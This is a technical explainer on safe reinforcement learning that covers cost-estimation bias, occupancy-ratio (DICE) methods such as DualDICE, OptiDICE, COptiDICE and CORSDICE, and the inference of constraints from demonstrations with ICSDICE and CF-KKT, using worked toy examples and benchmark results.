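SafeQIL uses SAC and recalculates the safety term whenever it draws a transition from its replay buffer. Its classifier compares the demonstrations with unweighted samples from this buffer. These samples come from a mixture of past learners, much as in the two-player game.

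Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, with 40 human demonstrations per task and three seeds. The table gives the average reward and safety cost per episode. The adversarial method also uses SAC, and the variational method comes from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues.

| Task | SafeQIL: reward, cost | Adversarial: reward, cost | Variational: reward, cost | SAC without constraints: reward, cost | Human: reward, cost |
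|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3, 34 | 7.2, 45 | 21.9, 63 | 27.5, 49 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle | 27.1, 29 | 11.9, 34 | 26.3, 5 | 58.8, 392 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8, 70 | 0.1, 98 | −14.1, 35 | 19.5, 299 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6, 57 | 0.8, 88 | −9.1, 56 | 1.5, 245 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL incurred lower safety costs than the unconstrained agent and the adversarial method on every task. It also incurred lower costs than both configurations of the maximum-likelihood method of Anwar and colleagues. But its reward was lower than the adversarial method's on three tasks, and negative on two. The human demonstrators incurred no cost, so none of the learned policies was close to their level of safety. The results were also noisy. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73, larger than the mean.

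Papadopoulos and Vouros removed parts of the method one at a time on the goal task. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose from 34 to 45. Without the limit on those states' values, the average cost fell slightly, to 29, but varied much more between seeds. Performance generally got worse as they added demonstrations, up to eight times as many. They suspect the person giving the demonstrations changed strategy between sessions.

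The safety term measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how dangerous it is. If three bridge demonstrations all happened to use the high route, SafeQIL would treat the detour as unsafe, just as the maximum-likelihood method might ban it. SafeQIL also doesn't produce a separate constraint that could be transferred to a different task.

### Underestimated costs

A value function learned from old data can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and the estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. A policy that minimises the estimated cost picks an action with an estimate of 0.5 three times out of four, so the average estimate for the chosen action is 0.75. One-step learning uses this estimate in the target for the previous step, so the errors accumulate. With ten such choices in a row, the true cost is 10, but the estimate at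 the start averages 7.5.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier severely underestimates cost and frequently violates constraints. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports the same bias in constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which trains on fresh samples. The bias comes from minimising a noisy estimate, whether the data is old or fresh.

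Such errors matter more for costs than for rewards. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that an error in the estimated rewards is harmless as long as the actions stay in the right order. An estimated cost also has to be compared with a budget. If every estimate is 25% too low, the actions stay in the same order, but a policy with a true cost of 0.8 appears to meet a budget of 0.6.

Most remedies raise the estimated cost. Both *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Don't Trade Off Safety* train several cost critics and use an upper confidence bound, which in the second paper is the critics' average estimate plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Using this bound makes the policy safer but rules out some acceptable policies. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimates for unsafe or unfamiliar state-action pairs above a minimum. *Controlling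 Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* records high-cost regions and adds an extra cost there.

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) instead estimate the distribution of future safety costs and leave out extreme values. They also limit the safety cost of exploration, which they identify as a second source of violations. On simulated speed-control, navigation and driving tasks, their method learned from relatively few samples and kept safety costs under control during data collection.

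SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating rewards. For a separate cost critic, the higher estimate would be the cautious choice. SafeQIL can use the lower estimate because its value function includes safety penalties as negative rewards.

These remedies all assume that the agent observes the true cost. In constraint inference, an error in the critic can also affect the learned constraint. Suppose the expert takes the low bridge on 10% of crossings and the current c is correct, but the critic underestimates costs, so the learner takes the bridge on 15%. The gradient is then 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 per plank, and the algorithm makes c stricter than it should be. If the critic instead overestimates costs and the learner takes the bridge on only 5% of crossings, the gradient is +0.05, and the algorithm relaxes c. In both cases the learner may end up matching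 the expert, but only because the error in c offsets the critic's error.

An upper confidence bound could therefore make the learned constraint too lax for any agent with more accurate value estimates. One way to prevent this is to adjust λ according to the measured cost of fresh rollouts, which would correct the learner's behaviour without changing c. This is a reason to keep the multiplier even where it is mathematically redundant.

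## Estimating ratios of state visits instead of whole trajectories

A critic does not supply the visit frequencies that the constraint update requires. The occupancy ratio recovers them from another policy's data. If ρ_π is the target policy's occupancy measure and ρ_D is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, the ratio is

w(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / ρ_D(s, a).

Multiplying each recorded step by its ratio turns an average over the data into an average over the target policy's visits. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) point out in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* that the same ratios work for rewards, costs and visit frequencies. The ratios also work for the gradient term ∇ log ζ(s, a). ICSDICE, a method for inferring constraints from a fixed dataset, builds on such ratios. The ratios do not help with properties of whole rollouts, such as the share that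 break a constraint at least once.

### A loop with two states

On the bridge there is only one decision, so the occupancy ratios are the same as the ordinary importance weights. The difference appears when decisions repeat. Suppose an agent in state A can take a risky action, which leads to state B, or a safe action, which keeps it in A. From B it always returns to A. The behaviour policy takes the risk half the time, and the target policy takes it one time in five. In the long run, the steps divide up as follows:

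| Step | Share of the data | Share under the target | Ratio of action probabilities | Occupancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action in A | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Safe action in A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Return from B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.5 |

A third of the steps in the data are in B. Multiplying by the occupancy ratio of 0.5 gives one sixth, the correct share for the target. Weighting each step by its action probabilities alone would leave the share at one third, because B has only one action.

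Whole-rollout weights are useless here for long rollouts. Over ten steps from A, the average squared weight is 19, so 100 recorded rollouts have an effective sample size of about five. Over 100 steps, the average squared weight is about five trillion. A typical 100-step rollout has a weight of less than a millionth, while one that takes the safe action every time has a weight of 1.6¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁰. The occupancy ratios stay at or below 2 however long the rollout is.

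Many histories can lead to the same state, and the occupancy ratio is in effect the average of their importance weights. The variation from early actions therefore averages out instead of multiplying over the rollout. Averaging works because the future depends only on the current state. If every history led to a different state, as in the problems for which Jiang and Li proved their lower bound, there would be nothing to average.

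The ratios can still be large when the data are sparse. If the behaviour policy took the risk only once in 1,000 visits to A, the ratio for B would be about 167. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, notes that the long-run ratio does not grow with the horizon if the influence of the starting state fades quickly, but that the ratio must still be finite. The faster this influence fades, the shorter a run can be for the long-run ratio to be a good approximation.

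### The flow equation

We worked out the ratios above from both policies' known visit frequencies. In practice the target's frequencies are unknown, but every occupancy measure satisfies a flow equation:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · [(1 − γ) · μ(s) + γ · Σ ρ_π(s̄, ā) · P(s | s̄, ā)],

where the sum is over all state-action pairs (s̄, ā) that might have come before. The agent is in a state either because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere else, and the policy then divides those visits among the actions. Replacing ρ_π with w · ρ_D leaves w as the only unknown that the data cannot supply directly.

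Without discounting, we can solve the flow equation for the loop in a few lines. The data contain visits to B, risky actions and safe actions equally often. The target visits B exactly as often as it takes the risky action, so those two ratios are equal. It takes the safe action four times as often as the risky one, so the safe ratio is four times the risky ratio. Doubling all three ratios would still satisfy the flow equation, so we also require them to average one over the data. This gives 0.5 for B, 2 for the safe action and 0.5 for the risky action. *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) adds the same averaging condition for undiscounted problems.

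This calculation used the recorded steps and the target policy's action probabilities, but not the behaviour policy's, so the same approach works for logs from unknown operators or from several policies mixed together.

With too many states to list, an algorithm can instead check the flow equation through test functions. Multiply both sides by any function ν(s, a) and sum over all pairs:

average over the data of w(s, a) · [ν(s, a) − γ · ν(s′, a′)] = (1 − γ) · (average of ν(s₀, a₀))

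Here s′ is the recorded next state, s₀ is a starting state, and the target policy chooses the actions a′ and a₀. The correct w satisfies this equation for every ν. An algorithm can therefore find the ν that gives the largest imbalance, adjust w to remove it, and repeat. This is a saddle-point problem, in which one function is chosen to minimise an objective and another to maximise it.

### DualDICE

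Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, derive such a problem. DICE stands for "distribution correction estimation", and the derivation has four steps.

1. For positive m, the expression ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. Applying this to every state-action pair at once, the function x(s, a) that minimises ½ · (average of x² over the data) − (average of x under the target) is the occupancy ratio. The second average is a problem, because there are no samples from the target.

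2. Write x(s, a) as ν(s, a) minus γ times the expected value of ν(s′, a′). Adding up the discounted values of x along a target rollout, every later ν appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first is left, so the average of x under the target equals (1 − γ) times the average of ν(s₀, a₀), which requires only starting states.

3. The objective is now ½ · (average over the data of [ν(s, a) − γ · expected ν(s′, a′)]²) − (1 − γ) · (average of ν(s₀, a₀)). The expectation inside the square causes trouble when the next state is random, since squaring a single sample adds its variance.

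4. Replace the square using the identity ½x² = max over w of (xw − ½w²), in which the best w is x itself. The result is

min over ν, max over w of: average over the data of [w(s, a) · (ν(s, a) − γ · ν(s′, a′)) − ½ · w(s, a)²] − (1 − γ) · (average of ν(s₀, a₀)).

The next state now appears only in a linear term, so one sample of it is enough for an unbiased estimate. At the solution, w is the occupancy ratio. The function ν is the test function for the flow equation. If w left any imbalance, some ν could make the objective arbitrarily low.

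For the loop with γ = 0.9, a start in A and the same data, the solution is ν = 13.35 for the risky action, 15.85 for the safe action and 14.27 in B. In A, the target's average ν is 0.2 × 13.35 + 0.8 × 15.85 = 15.35. Subtracting 0.9 times the target's average ν in the next state from each value gives ratios of 0.51 for the risky action, 2.03 for the safe action and 0.46 in B. These differ a little from the long-run ratios because discounting gives extra weight to the early steps, and the agent starts in A.

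DualDICE assumes that the data cover every state-action pair the target policy visits and that the ratios are bounded. The bound on its mean squared error includes a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√N, a term for how well the chosen functions can represent the solution, and a term for how close training gets to that solution. The last term is hard to characterise for neural networks.

Nachum and colleagues compared DualDICE with an earlier method that also uses the flow equation but needs the ratio of action probabilities at every step. The two performed about equally well on a small taxi-driving task, where both could be solved exactly. With neural networks, DualDICE gave stable estimates on a pole-balancing task and a robot-arm task, and its estimates were more accurate when the behaviour policy was closer to the target. The earlier method had high variance and was too unstable to learn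 anything on the robot arm. Replacing ½x² in the DualDICE objective with ⅔|x|^(3/2) leads to the same ratios in theory, but gave the most accurate estimates in practice.

Saddle-point methods depend on the test function ν being flexible enough to detect every imbalance. The newer method of van der Laan and Kallus doesn't use a test function. It starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere, uses the recorded transitions to move the weighted data one step forward under the target policy, fits new ratios to the result, and repeats. On the loop with γ = 0.9, the ratios after three rounds are 0.51, 2.02 and 0.47, which are close to the solution. In theory, each exact round shrinks the KL divergence from the true ratios to at most γ times its previous value. The main requirement is that the fitted model can represent the true ratios, though coverage is still necessary.

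### Choosing a policy through its ratio

DualDICE evaluates a policy that someone has already chosen. In constraint inference, the learner's policy is itself unknown after each change to the constraint. OptiDICE finds the policy and its occupancy ratio together. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so it searches over occupancy measures directly:

maximise (expected reward under ρ) − α · (average over the data of ½ · (w − 1)²),

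where w = ρ/ρ_D and ρ must satisfy the flow equation summed over actions. The second term penalises visit frequencies that differ from the data's, and α sets its strength. (This is one of several possible penalties. For continuous tasks Lee, Jeon and colleagues use a softened version of it.)

Each state's flow equation gets a Lagrange multiplier ν(s), which behaves like the value of that state. Define

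e(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected ν(s′)) − ν(s).

This is roughly how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. For any ν, the best ratio then has a formula:

w(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e(s, a)/α)

Good actions get more weight than they have in the data, and sufficiently bad ones get none. Substituting the formula back removes the inner maximisation and leaves a single convex minimisation over ν. It only needs to evaluate recorded actions, whereas a critic has to estimate values for actions that the data may not contain. Multiplying each ratio by the corresponding frequency in the data and normalising within each state gives the policy.

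On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, OptiDICE beat the best of eight earlier algorithms on seven of 15 tasks. It scored 156 on the largest maze, where the best earlier algorithm scored 41, but only 22 on one walking task, where the best earlier algorithm scored 81.

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) adds a cost constraint to this formulation by requiring the average of w · c over the data to stay within the budget. The constraint replaces r with r − λc in the formula for e, and the algorithm adjusts λ according to the estimated cost.

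Suppose that in the loop each risky action earns a reward of 1, each step in B costs 1, and the budget is an average cost of one sixth per step. With α = 1 and no budget, the best policy takes the risky action on 64% of visits to A and spends 39% of its time in B. With the budget, λ rises to 4 and the ratios become 0.5, 2 and 0.5, which match the target policy from the earlier example. As α approaches zero, λ falls to 1. The additional 3 at α = 1 offsets the pull toward the data, which spend twice as long in B as the budget allows.

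### An upper estimate of cost

That calculation used exact data shares. With a finite dataset, optimisation biases the cost estimate downwards, as it does with a critic. COptiDICE therefore compares the budget with a deliberately high estimate. It chooses the reweighting p̃ of the recorded samples that maximises the estimated cost, provided that the KL divergence of p̃ from the data is at most ε and the reweighted visits still satisfy the flow equation.

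This too reduces to a minimisation that needs only recorded samples:

min over τ ≥ 0 and χ of: τ · log(average over the data of exp(g/τ)) + τε,

with g = w(s, a) · [c(s, a) + γ · χ(s′) − χ(s)] + (1 − γ) · χ(s₀).

The multiplier τ enforces the limit on the divergence, and the function χ enforces the flow equation. The exponential gives more weight to samples with high cost. Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary estimate.

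Without the flow equation, an ε of 0.01 would let the share of B in the data rise from 0.33 to 0.40, which would raise the estimated cost from 0.167 to 0.20. The flow equation and the requirement that ratios average one prevent any change in the loop. Every risky action leads to B and every visit to B ends in A, so the observed transitions leave nothing uncertain. The extra margin appears only when starting states or transitions are random.

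The upper estimate treats the ratios as given, so it doesn't account for errors in the network's estimates of them. CoinDICE, the method that inspired it, also recalculates the ratios, and with a suitable ε it gives a valid confidence bound as the dataset grows. COptiDICE gives up that guarantee to avoid a nested optimisation, so ε is just a setting to tune. The upper estimate also doesn't make up for missing data. If the dataset contains no low crossings of the bridge, the upper estimate of their cost is zero.

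Van der Laan and Kallus handle incomplete coverage differently, by counting the target policy's visits only until it first reaches a state-action pair outside the data. This gives a cautious lower bound for non-negative rewards, but a lower bound on costs can make a policy look safer than it is. On the expert's bridge recordings, the method would estimate that the unconstrained learner uses no planks per crossing, when the true average is 3.6.

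Lee, Paduraru and colleagues tested COptiDICE on 10,000 randomly generated problems with a budget of 0.1, using behaviour policies with a true cost of 0.09 or 0.11. When the behaviour policy was over budget, behaviour cloning, the other baselines and COptiDICE without the upper estimate all violated the constraint severely. Only the full method generally met the constraint, though it gave up some reward when the dataset was very small. On simulated control tasks where 80% of the recorded rollouts were safe, the version without the upper estimate frequently broke the constraint, and the full version broke it less often.

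*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls off-policy evaluation highly unstable and presents a method that learns within a cost limit without it. Avoiding off-policy evaluation makes sense if the aim is a safe policy, but constraint inference requires an estimate of the learner's state visits.

### When the ratio is no longer an occupancy ratio

OptiDICE often performs worse than value-based methods on large continuous tasks, and several later algorithms improve it by using a semi-gradient. When they adjust ν, they treat the next state's value ν(s′) as a fixed number, much as a critic does with its training target. They also replace the starting states with states from the data. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) found in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that treating ν(s′) as fixed changes what the algorithm estimates.

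At the minimum of the original objective, the derivative with respect to ν(s) is zero. That derivative is the flow into state s minus the flow out of it, because ν(s) appears both where s is the current state and where it is the next one. The semi-gradient drops the second appearance. The derivative is then zero whenever

Σₐ w(s, a) · b(a | s) = 1 in every state,

where b is the behaviour policy. This is the condition for w to be a ratio of action probabilities, π(a | s)/b(a | s). Nothing connects one state to the next any more, so w corrects for the target's choices within each state but not for how often it gets there.

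In the loop, the semi-gradient ratios for the target policy are 0.4, 1.6 and 1. The ratio in B is 1 for every policy, so the estimated cost of visits to B is always one third. With a budget of one sixth, the algorithm would raise λ forever, even for a learner that never took the risk. If only a sixth of the visits in the data were to B and the budget were 0.2, the estimate would always be within budget, and λ would fall to zero however risky the learner became. A constraint update with the same ratios would compare the expert's visits to B with the old policy's, so its gradient would again be stale.

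People use the semi-gradient shortcut because it always leaves at least one action in a state with a positive ratio. OptiDICE can give every action in a state a ratio of zero, which leaves the policy undefined there even though the data include that state. The policy learned with the shortcut is also sound, because extracting it requires only the relative weights of the actions within each state. The error affects only estimates that depend on how often the policy visits each state, so researchers who test reward alone have no reason to notice it.

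Kim, Seo and colleagues correct it by keeping the action ratio and estimating the missing state ratio separately:

w(s, a) = w(s) · w(a | s)

Once w(a | s) is known, the flow equation determines w(s). In the loop, w(B) must be 0.4 times w(A), and the ratios must average one, so w(A) is 1.25 and w(B) is 0.5. Multiplying these by the values of w(a | s), which are 0.4 and 1.6 in A and 1 in B, gives the correct state-action ratios of 0.5, 2 and 0.5. For larger problems, the method solves another convex minimisation and uses an extra network to reduce the bias from using single samples.

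They tested the correction by estimating the returns of policies trained with the semi-gradient method on three simulated robots. The table gives the root mean squared error of these estimates. IHOPE is an earlier method that also recovers state ratios from action ratios, but by solving a saddle-point problem.

| Estimator | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-gradient ratios, uncorrected | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
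| With the state ratio | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| IHOPE | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The comparison is slightly unfavourable to DualDICE because it needs an explicit policy, which the researchers first had to extract from the ratios. Still, its error on HalfCheetah was larger than that of the uncorrected ratios, so a method that estimates the right quantity in theory can do badly with neural networks.

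The full algorithm, CORSDICE, alternates between the semi-gradient update on r − λc and a corrected cost estimate, which it uses to adjust λ. The next table gives average results from DSRL, a benchmark for offline learning under constraints. The benchmark scales costs so that 1 is the limit, and each result is an average over five seeds.

| Tasks | CORSDICE: reward, cost | COptiDICE: reward, cost | Cloning safe rollouts: reward, cost |
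|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21) | 0.40, 0.71 | 0.48, 1.78 | 0.35, 0.68 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.54, 0.77 | 0.59, 1.47 | 0.49, 0.84 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.73, 1.58 | 0.45, 0.18 |

CORSDICE was the only one of the seven methods to keep its average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks. COptiDICE exceeded the limit on average in all three groups, so its upper estimate of the cost was too low here. CORSDICE's advantage over imitating the safe rollouts is modest in the first two groups, but imitation requires knowing which rollouts were safe. In constraint inference, the algorithm is still trying to learn the cost function that would identify them.

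### The coverage assumption

Occupancy ratios require coverage, just as importance weights do. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), which discusses the same correction for safe learning, states coverage as a formal assumption before defining the ratio.

ReDICE (ICML 2026) removes the assumption for one kind of problem. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* describes it as a method for imitating an expert from a few demonstrations and a larger set of imperfect rollouts. Earlier DICE methods either assume that the data cover the necessary behaviour or add a penalty for departing from the dataset, which limits how well the learner can match the expert. ReDICE instead compares mixtures of distributions while keeping the original goal of matching the expert. Mixtures help in general because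 a distribution's ratio to a mixture containing it is bounded. If the expert's data make up a tenth of the mixture, for example, the expert's ratio to the mixture is at most 10, even in states that the imperfect rollouts never reach.

ReDICE outperformed earlier methods on standard robot benchmarks and on a maritime navigation task with real data, particularly when expert data were scarce. SafeDICE, a related imitation method, adds examples labelled as unsafe. Constraint inference also depends on the routes the expert avoids, and if no dataset in the mixture includes the low bridge, there is no evidence about what happens on it.

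## Inferring constraints from a fixed dataset

Suppose an algorithm has the expert's demonstrations and recordings of other travellers, who may or may not have obeyed the constraint. The recordings don't include labels for which crossings violated it, but the algorithm can infer some of the violations from the reward for each crossing.

### From higher reward to violation

The argument runs as follows:

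1. The expert earns as much reward as the constraint allows.
2. We know the reward function.
3. Some other behaviour earns more than the expert.
4. Therefore, that behaviour breaks the constraint somewhere.

In the bridge example, the rewards are the logarithms of the three weights: 1.79 for the low bridge, 1.10 for the high bridge and 0 for the detour. A perfectly optimal expert who is forbidden to use the low bridge always takes the high one. A recorded crossing of the low bridge earned 0.69 more than the expert does, so it must have broken the constraint. We can't tell from this argument whether the detour is allowed, because an optimal expert would avoid it either way.

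The comparison has to be between average rewards over the same starting points. A single rollout can earn more than the expert's average without breaking any rule, either through luck in a random environment or by starting closer to the goal. Liu and colleagues therefore state the argument in terms of occupancy measures. They call an occupancy measure a superior distribution if some policy can produce it and its expected reward is higher than the expert's.

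Real experts are rarely optimal. The imperfect expert from the earlier sections, who takes the detour a quarter of the time, earns 0.82 on average, whereas always taking the high bridge earns 1.10 and breaks no rule. The argument still works if we know that the expert falls short of the best permitted reward by at most ε, because any behaviour that beats the expert by more than ε must then be a violation. Here the shortfall is 0.27, and always taking the low bridge beats the expert by 0.97, so it must be a violation. It is harder to allow for options the expert doesn't know about. If there were also a safe ferry worth 1.5 that the expert had never heard of, we would wrongly infer that the ferry was forbidden.

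An error in the reward has the same effect, as when the simulator gave the low bridge too high a reward. Learning the reward and the constraint together leaves many possible answers, but Liu and colleagues describe a method that finds a unique answer by assuming that both are linear in a set of chosen features. They also describe a method by Lindner and colleagues that doesn't need a reward. It takes demonstrations from experts with different goals and permits only behaviour whose average features are a mixture of the experts' average features. This would forbid the low bridge, but also the ferry and anything else that nobody had demonstrated.

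Even when all the premises hold, they imply only that a violation happened somewhere. If the constraint is hard, every step that the expert also took must be allowed, which narrows the search. The violation could still be on any of the six planks, as with the likelihood gradient. Forbidding any one of them closes the bridge, but if the algorithm forbids the first and the lion is on the third, a traveller who can climb on at the second will still meet the lion.

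A soft constraint may not forbid any individual step. For example, an expert with a budget of 0.6 planks per crossing uses the low bridge one time in ten. Someone who uses it one time in five earns more and exceeds the budget, but every step they take is one the expert sometimes takes too.

### ICSDICE

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) turns the argument into an algorithm called ICSDICE, which mainly addresses hard constraints. The dataset combines expert demonstrations with other recordings. Like OptiDICE, the algorithm looks for the occupancy measure that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the data, but it also requires that measure to be zero wherever the current cost function is positive.

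If the solution earns more reward than the expert, it is a superior distribution. The cost function must then be positive on at least one state-action pair that this distribution visits and the expert does not. There are usually infinitely many superior distributions, but an algorithm can find one, add a cost, and search again under the new cost function.

Suppose half of the bridge recordings come from the imperfect expert and half from the unconstrained learner, so that 30% of crossings are low, 52.5% high and 17.5% detours. With OptiDICE's squared penalty and α = 1, the best reweighting has about 50% low crossings and 50% high ones, and earns 1.44, compared with the expert's 0.82. The expert also uses the high bridge, so the cost must go on the low one.

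With the low bridge forbidden, the next search gives 89% high crossings and 11% detours. This still earns more than the expert, at 0.98, but it uses only routes that the expert uses, so the algorithm has no other route to assign a cost to. It should stop, because the remaining difference in reward comes from the expert's imperfection.

Quan and colleagues add to the basic idea in two ways. They encourage sparsity, meaning few non-zero entries, so that the constraint is more likely to transfer to other tasks. They also discount both the learned distribution and the observed one, because comparing a discounted occupancy measure with raw counts would bias the estimate. With γ = 0.9, for example, the occupancy measure gives the sixth plank only 59% of the weight of the first, although the recordings contain equal numbers of both.

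They tested ICSDICE on grid worlds, a point maze and simulated robots, and report that it recovered constraints more accurately than other methods and worked on high-dimensional tasks. Zhang and colleagues later reran it on five of the robot tasks with its original datasets, which contain 50,000 expert transitions and 200,000 transitions from other policies per task. The policies trained with ICSDICE's constraints still broke the true constraint on 82 to 170 steps out of 1,000, averaged over ten seeds.

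### Someone has to commit the violations

The main objection to ICSDICE is that, by its own argument, it needs a dataset that contains violations. The search can only reweight recorded steps, so any distribution it finds that is better than the expert's consists of steps in the data. If the premises hold, that distribution contains a violation, so the data must contain one too. With a perfectly safe dataset and an optimal expert, the search would find nothing better than the expert, so the algorithm would learn no constraint.

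According to figures from Zhang and colleagues, between 23% and 74% of the non-expert transitions in the robot datasets break the hidden constraint, depending on the task. Nobody could responsibly collect such a dataset for a new vehicle. Violations are no problem in a simulator, though, and a plant's old accident records are still worth using because those violations have already happened.

Zhang and colleagues therefore developed CF-KKT, which learns the constraint from expert demonstrations alone. "CF" stands for "counterfactual", and "KKT" for the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which the solution of a constrained optimization problem must satisfy.

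### What the demonstrations imply by themselves

The KKT conditions express the reasoning behind constrained inverse optimal control in terms of gradients: if a small change to a demonstration would have earned more, a constraint must be blocking it. For a demonstrated step from state s to s′ with action a, CF-KKT uses the Lagrangian

−r(s, a) + λ · ĉ(s, a) + ν · (f̂(s, a) − s′).

Here f̂ is a model of the dynamics that the algorithm has fitted to the demonstrations, and ĉ is the learned constraint. A step is allowed if ĉ is zero or below, so unlike the cost functions used so far, ĉ can be negative. The multipliers λ and ν measure how strongly the constraint and the dynamics hold the expert back. The loss for training ĉ penalises four things:

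- a non-zero gradient of this Lagrangian, which would mean that the expert had passed up an available improvement;
- a positive ĉ on a demonstrated step;
- a non-zero product of λ and ĉ, because a constraint can only hold the expert back at its boundary;
- values of ĉ far from zero, so that the network does not put every demonstration deep inside the permitted region.

The exact conditions link each step to the next through ν. When Zhang and colleagues trained with these conditions, the loss became infinite or undefined on two robot tasks, and reward collapsed on the others. They therefore drop the links and treat each step separately.

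### Simulated variations

These conditions apply only to steps that the expert took. To learn about other steps, CF-KKT picks a stretch of 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and generates 64 variations of it by adding random noise to the actions and using f̂ to predict what would have happened. If a variation would have earned more reward than the expert's actions, the algorithm treats it as a violation and trains ĉ to be positive on average along it. The robot never carries out these variations.

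A variation can gain reward over 24 steps and lose more later. A car that accelerates into a bend is ahead until it has to brake. The algorithm therefore adds an estimate of future reward from the final state. The lemma that justifies the test uses the ideal version of this score:

J = Σ γʰ · r(sₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ · V*(s_H),

where the sum runs over the H steps of the variation and V*(s_H) is the most reward that anyone could earn from the final state without breaking the constraint. If no permitted continuation exists, V* is minus infinity. The lemma assumes that the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one overall. It concludes that any variation with a higher J than the expert's actions from the same state must break the constraint during those H steps.

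The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the variation breaks no rule but has a higher J.
2. Its J is then finite, so some permitted continuation exists from its final state.
3. Follow the variation, then the best permitted continuation. The whole path is permitted and earns J.
4. This is more than the expert earned from the same state, so the expert's trajectory was not the best permitted one after all.

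Because both paths start from the same state, an easier starting point cannot explain the difference. But the lemma requires a global optimum, whereas the KKT conditions require only a local one. If the noise can reach a better permitted path, the algorithm will forbid that path. The noise can move a variation far from the expert's behaviour. In the robot tasks, actions range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so an action that the expert set to 0 ends up at one of the limits 62% of the time.

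The practical test also differs from the lemma's. The algorithm replaces V* with an estimate V̂, fitted to the rewards the expert later earned, and V̂ does not fall to minus infinity in a forbidden state. In the robot tasks, 72% to 100% of the selected variations ended in a forbidden state, and the lemma's score would have rejected all of those. The reasoning can still work, because a permitted variation can pass the practical test only if the models overestimate its score relative to the expert's. However, the algorithm has to use the models where the demonstrations are sparse, which is where they are least reliable.

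Zhang and colleagues checked the selected variations against the true constraints. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the variations contained a violation, and 75% to 100% of their individual states violated the constraint. The model predicted these states, so the real dynamics might not lead to them. Zhang and colleagues did not report the violation rate among rejected variations, which would show how much the reward test adds. On two tasks, every selected variation broke the constraint at its first step, so almost any large disturbance might have done the same.

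### Mazes and robots

In four simulated mazes, each method had to find a forbidden region from about 30,000 expert transitions. ICSDICE and SMODICE also received 7,000 transitions that could include violations. Zhang and colleagues adapted SMODICE, an offline imitation method, to produce a map of forbidden states. They measured overlap as the area covered by both the learned and true regions, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. Overlap averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT, 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE.

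To put the methods on the same scale, they counted the 15% of grid points with the highest scores for each method as forbidden. The overlap therefore tests whether a method found the forbidden region's location and shape, but not whether it could judge the region's size.

They then used each learned map to plan routes to a goal. The table shows the percentage of time steps spent in the true forbidden region. Even the planner with the true map sometimes cut across a corner of that region.

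| Maze | SMODICE | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | True map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.5 | 17.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Wide | 22.6 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Disk | 18.1 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Zigzag | 23.0 | 20.9 | 9.3 | 6.0 |

CF-KKT achieved this while still reaching the goal. In the Zigzag maze, for instance, it succeeded from 18.7 of 20 starting points on average, compared with 17.3 for ICSDICE.

The next table gives violations per 1,000 steps on the five robot tasks, averaged over ten seeds.

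| Task | Constraint on | Violations in the non-expert data | SMODICE | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed | 23% | 86.8 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| BlockedAnt | joint speeds | 37% | 124.2 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| BlockedHopper | foot angle | 55% | 82.9 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | position | 49% | 313.1 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | forward speed | 74% | 37.6 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE. It also earned more reward on BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper, but less on the other three tasks. SMODICE had the fewest violations on Walker, but its reward was much lower.

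These experiments only partly answer the objection about unsafe data. CF-KKT learned the constraint from safe demonstrations, but Zhang and colleagues then trained the robots' policies on the full datasets, after removing the transitions that the learned constraint ruled out, so someone still had to supply unsafe data. They used the full datasets to keep the comparison with ICSDICE fair, and the mazes show that a planner can use the learned constraint without unsafe data.

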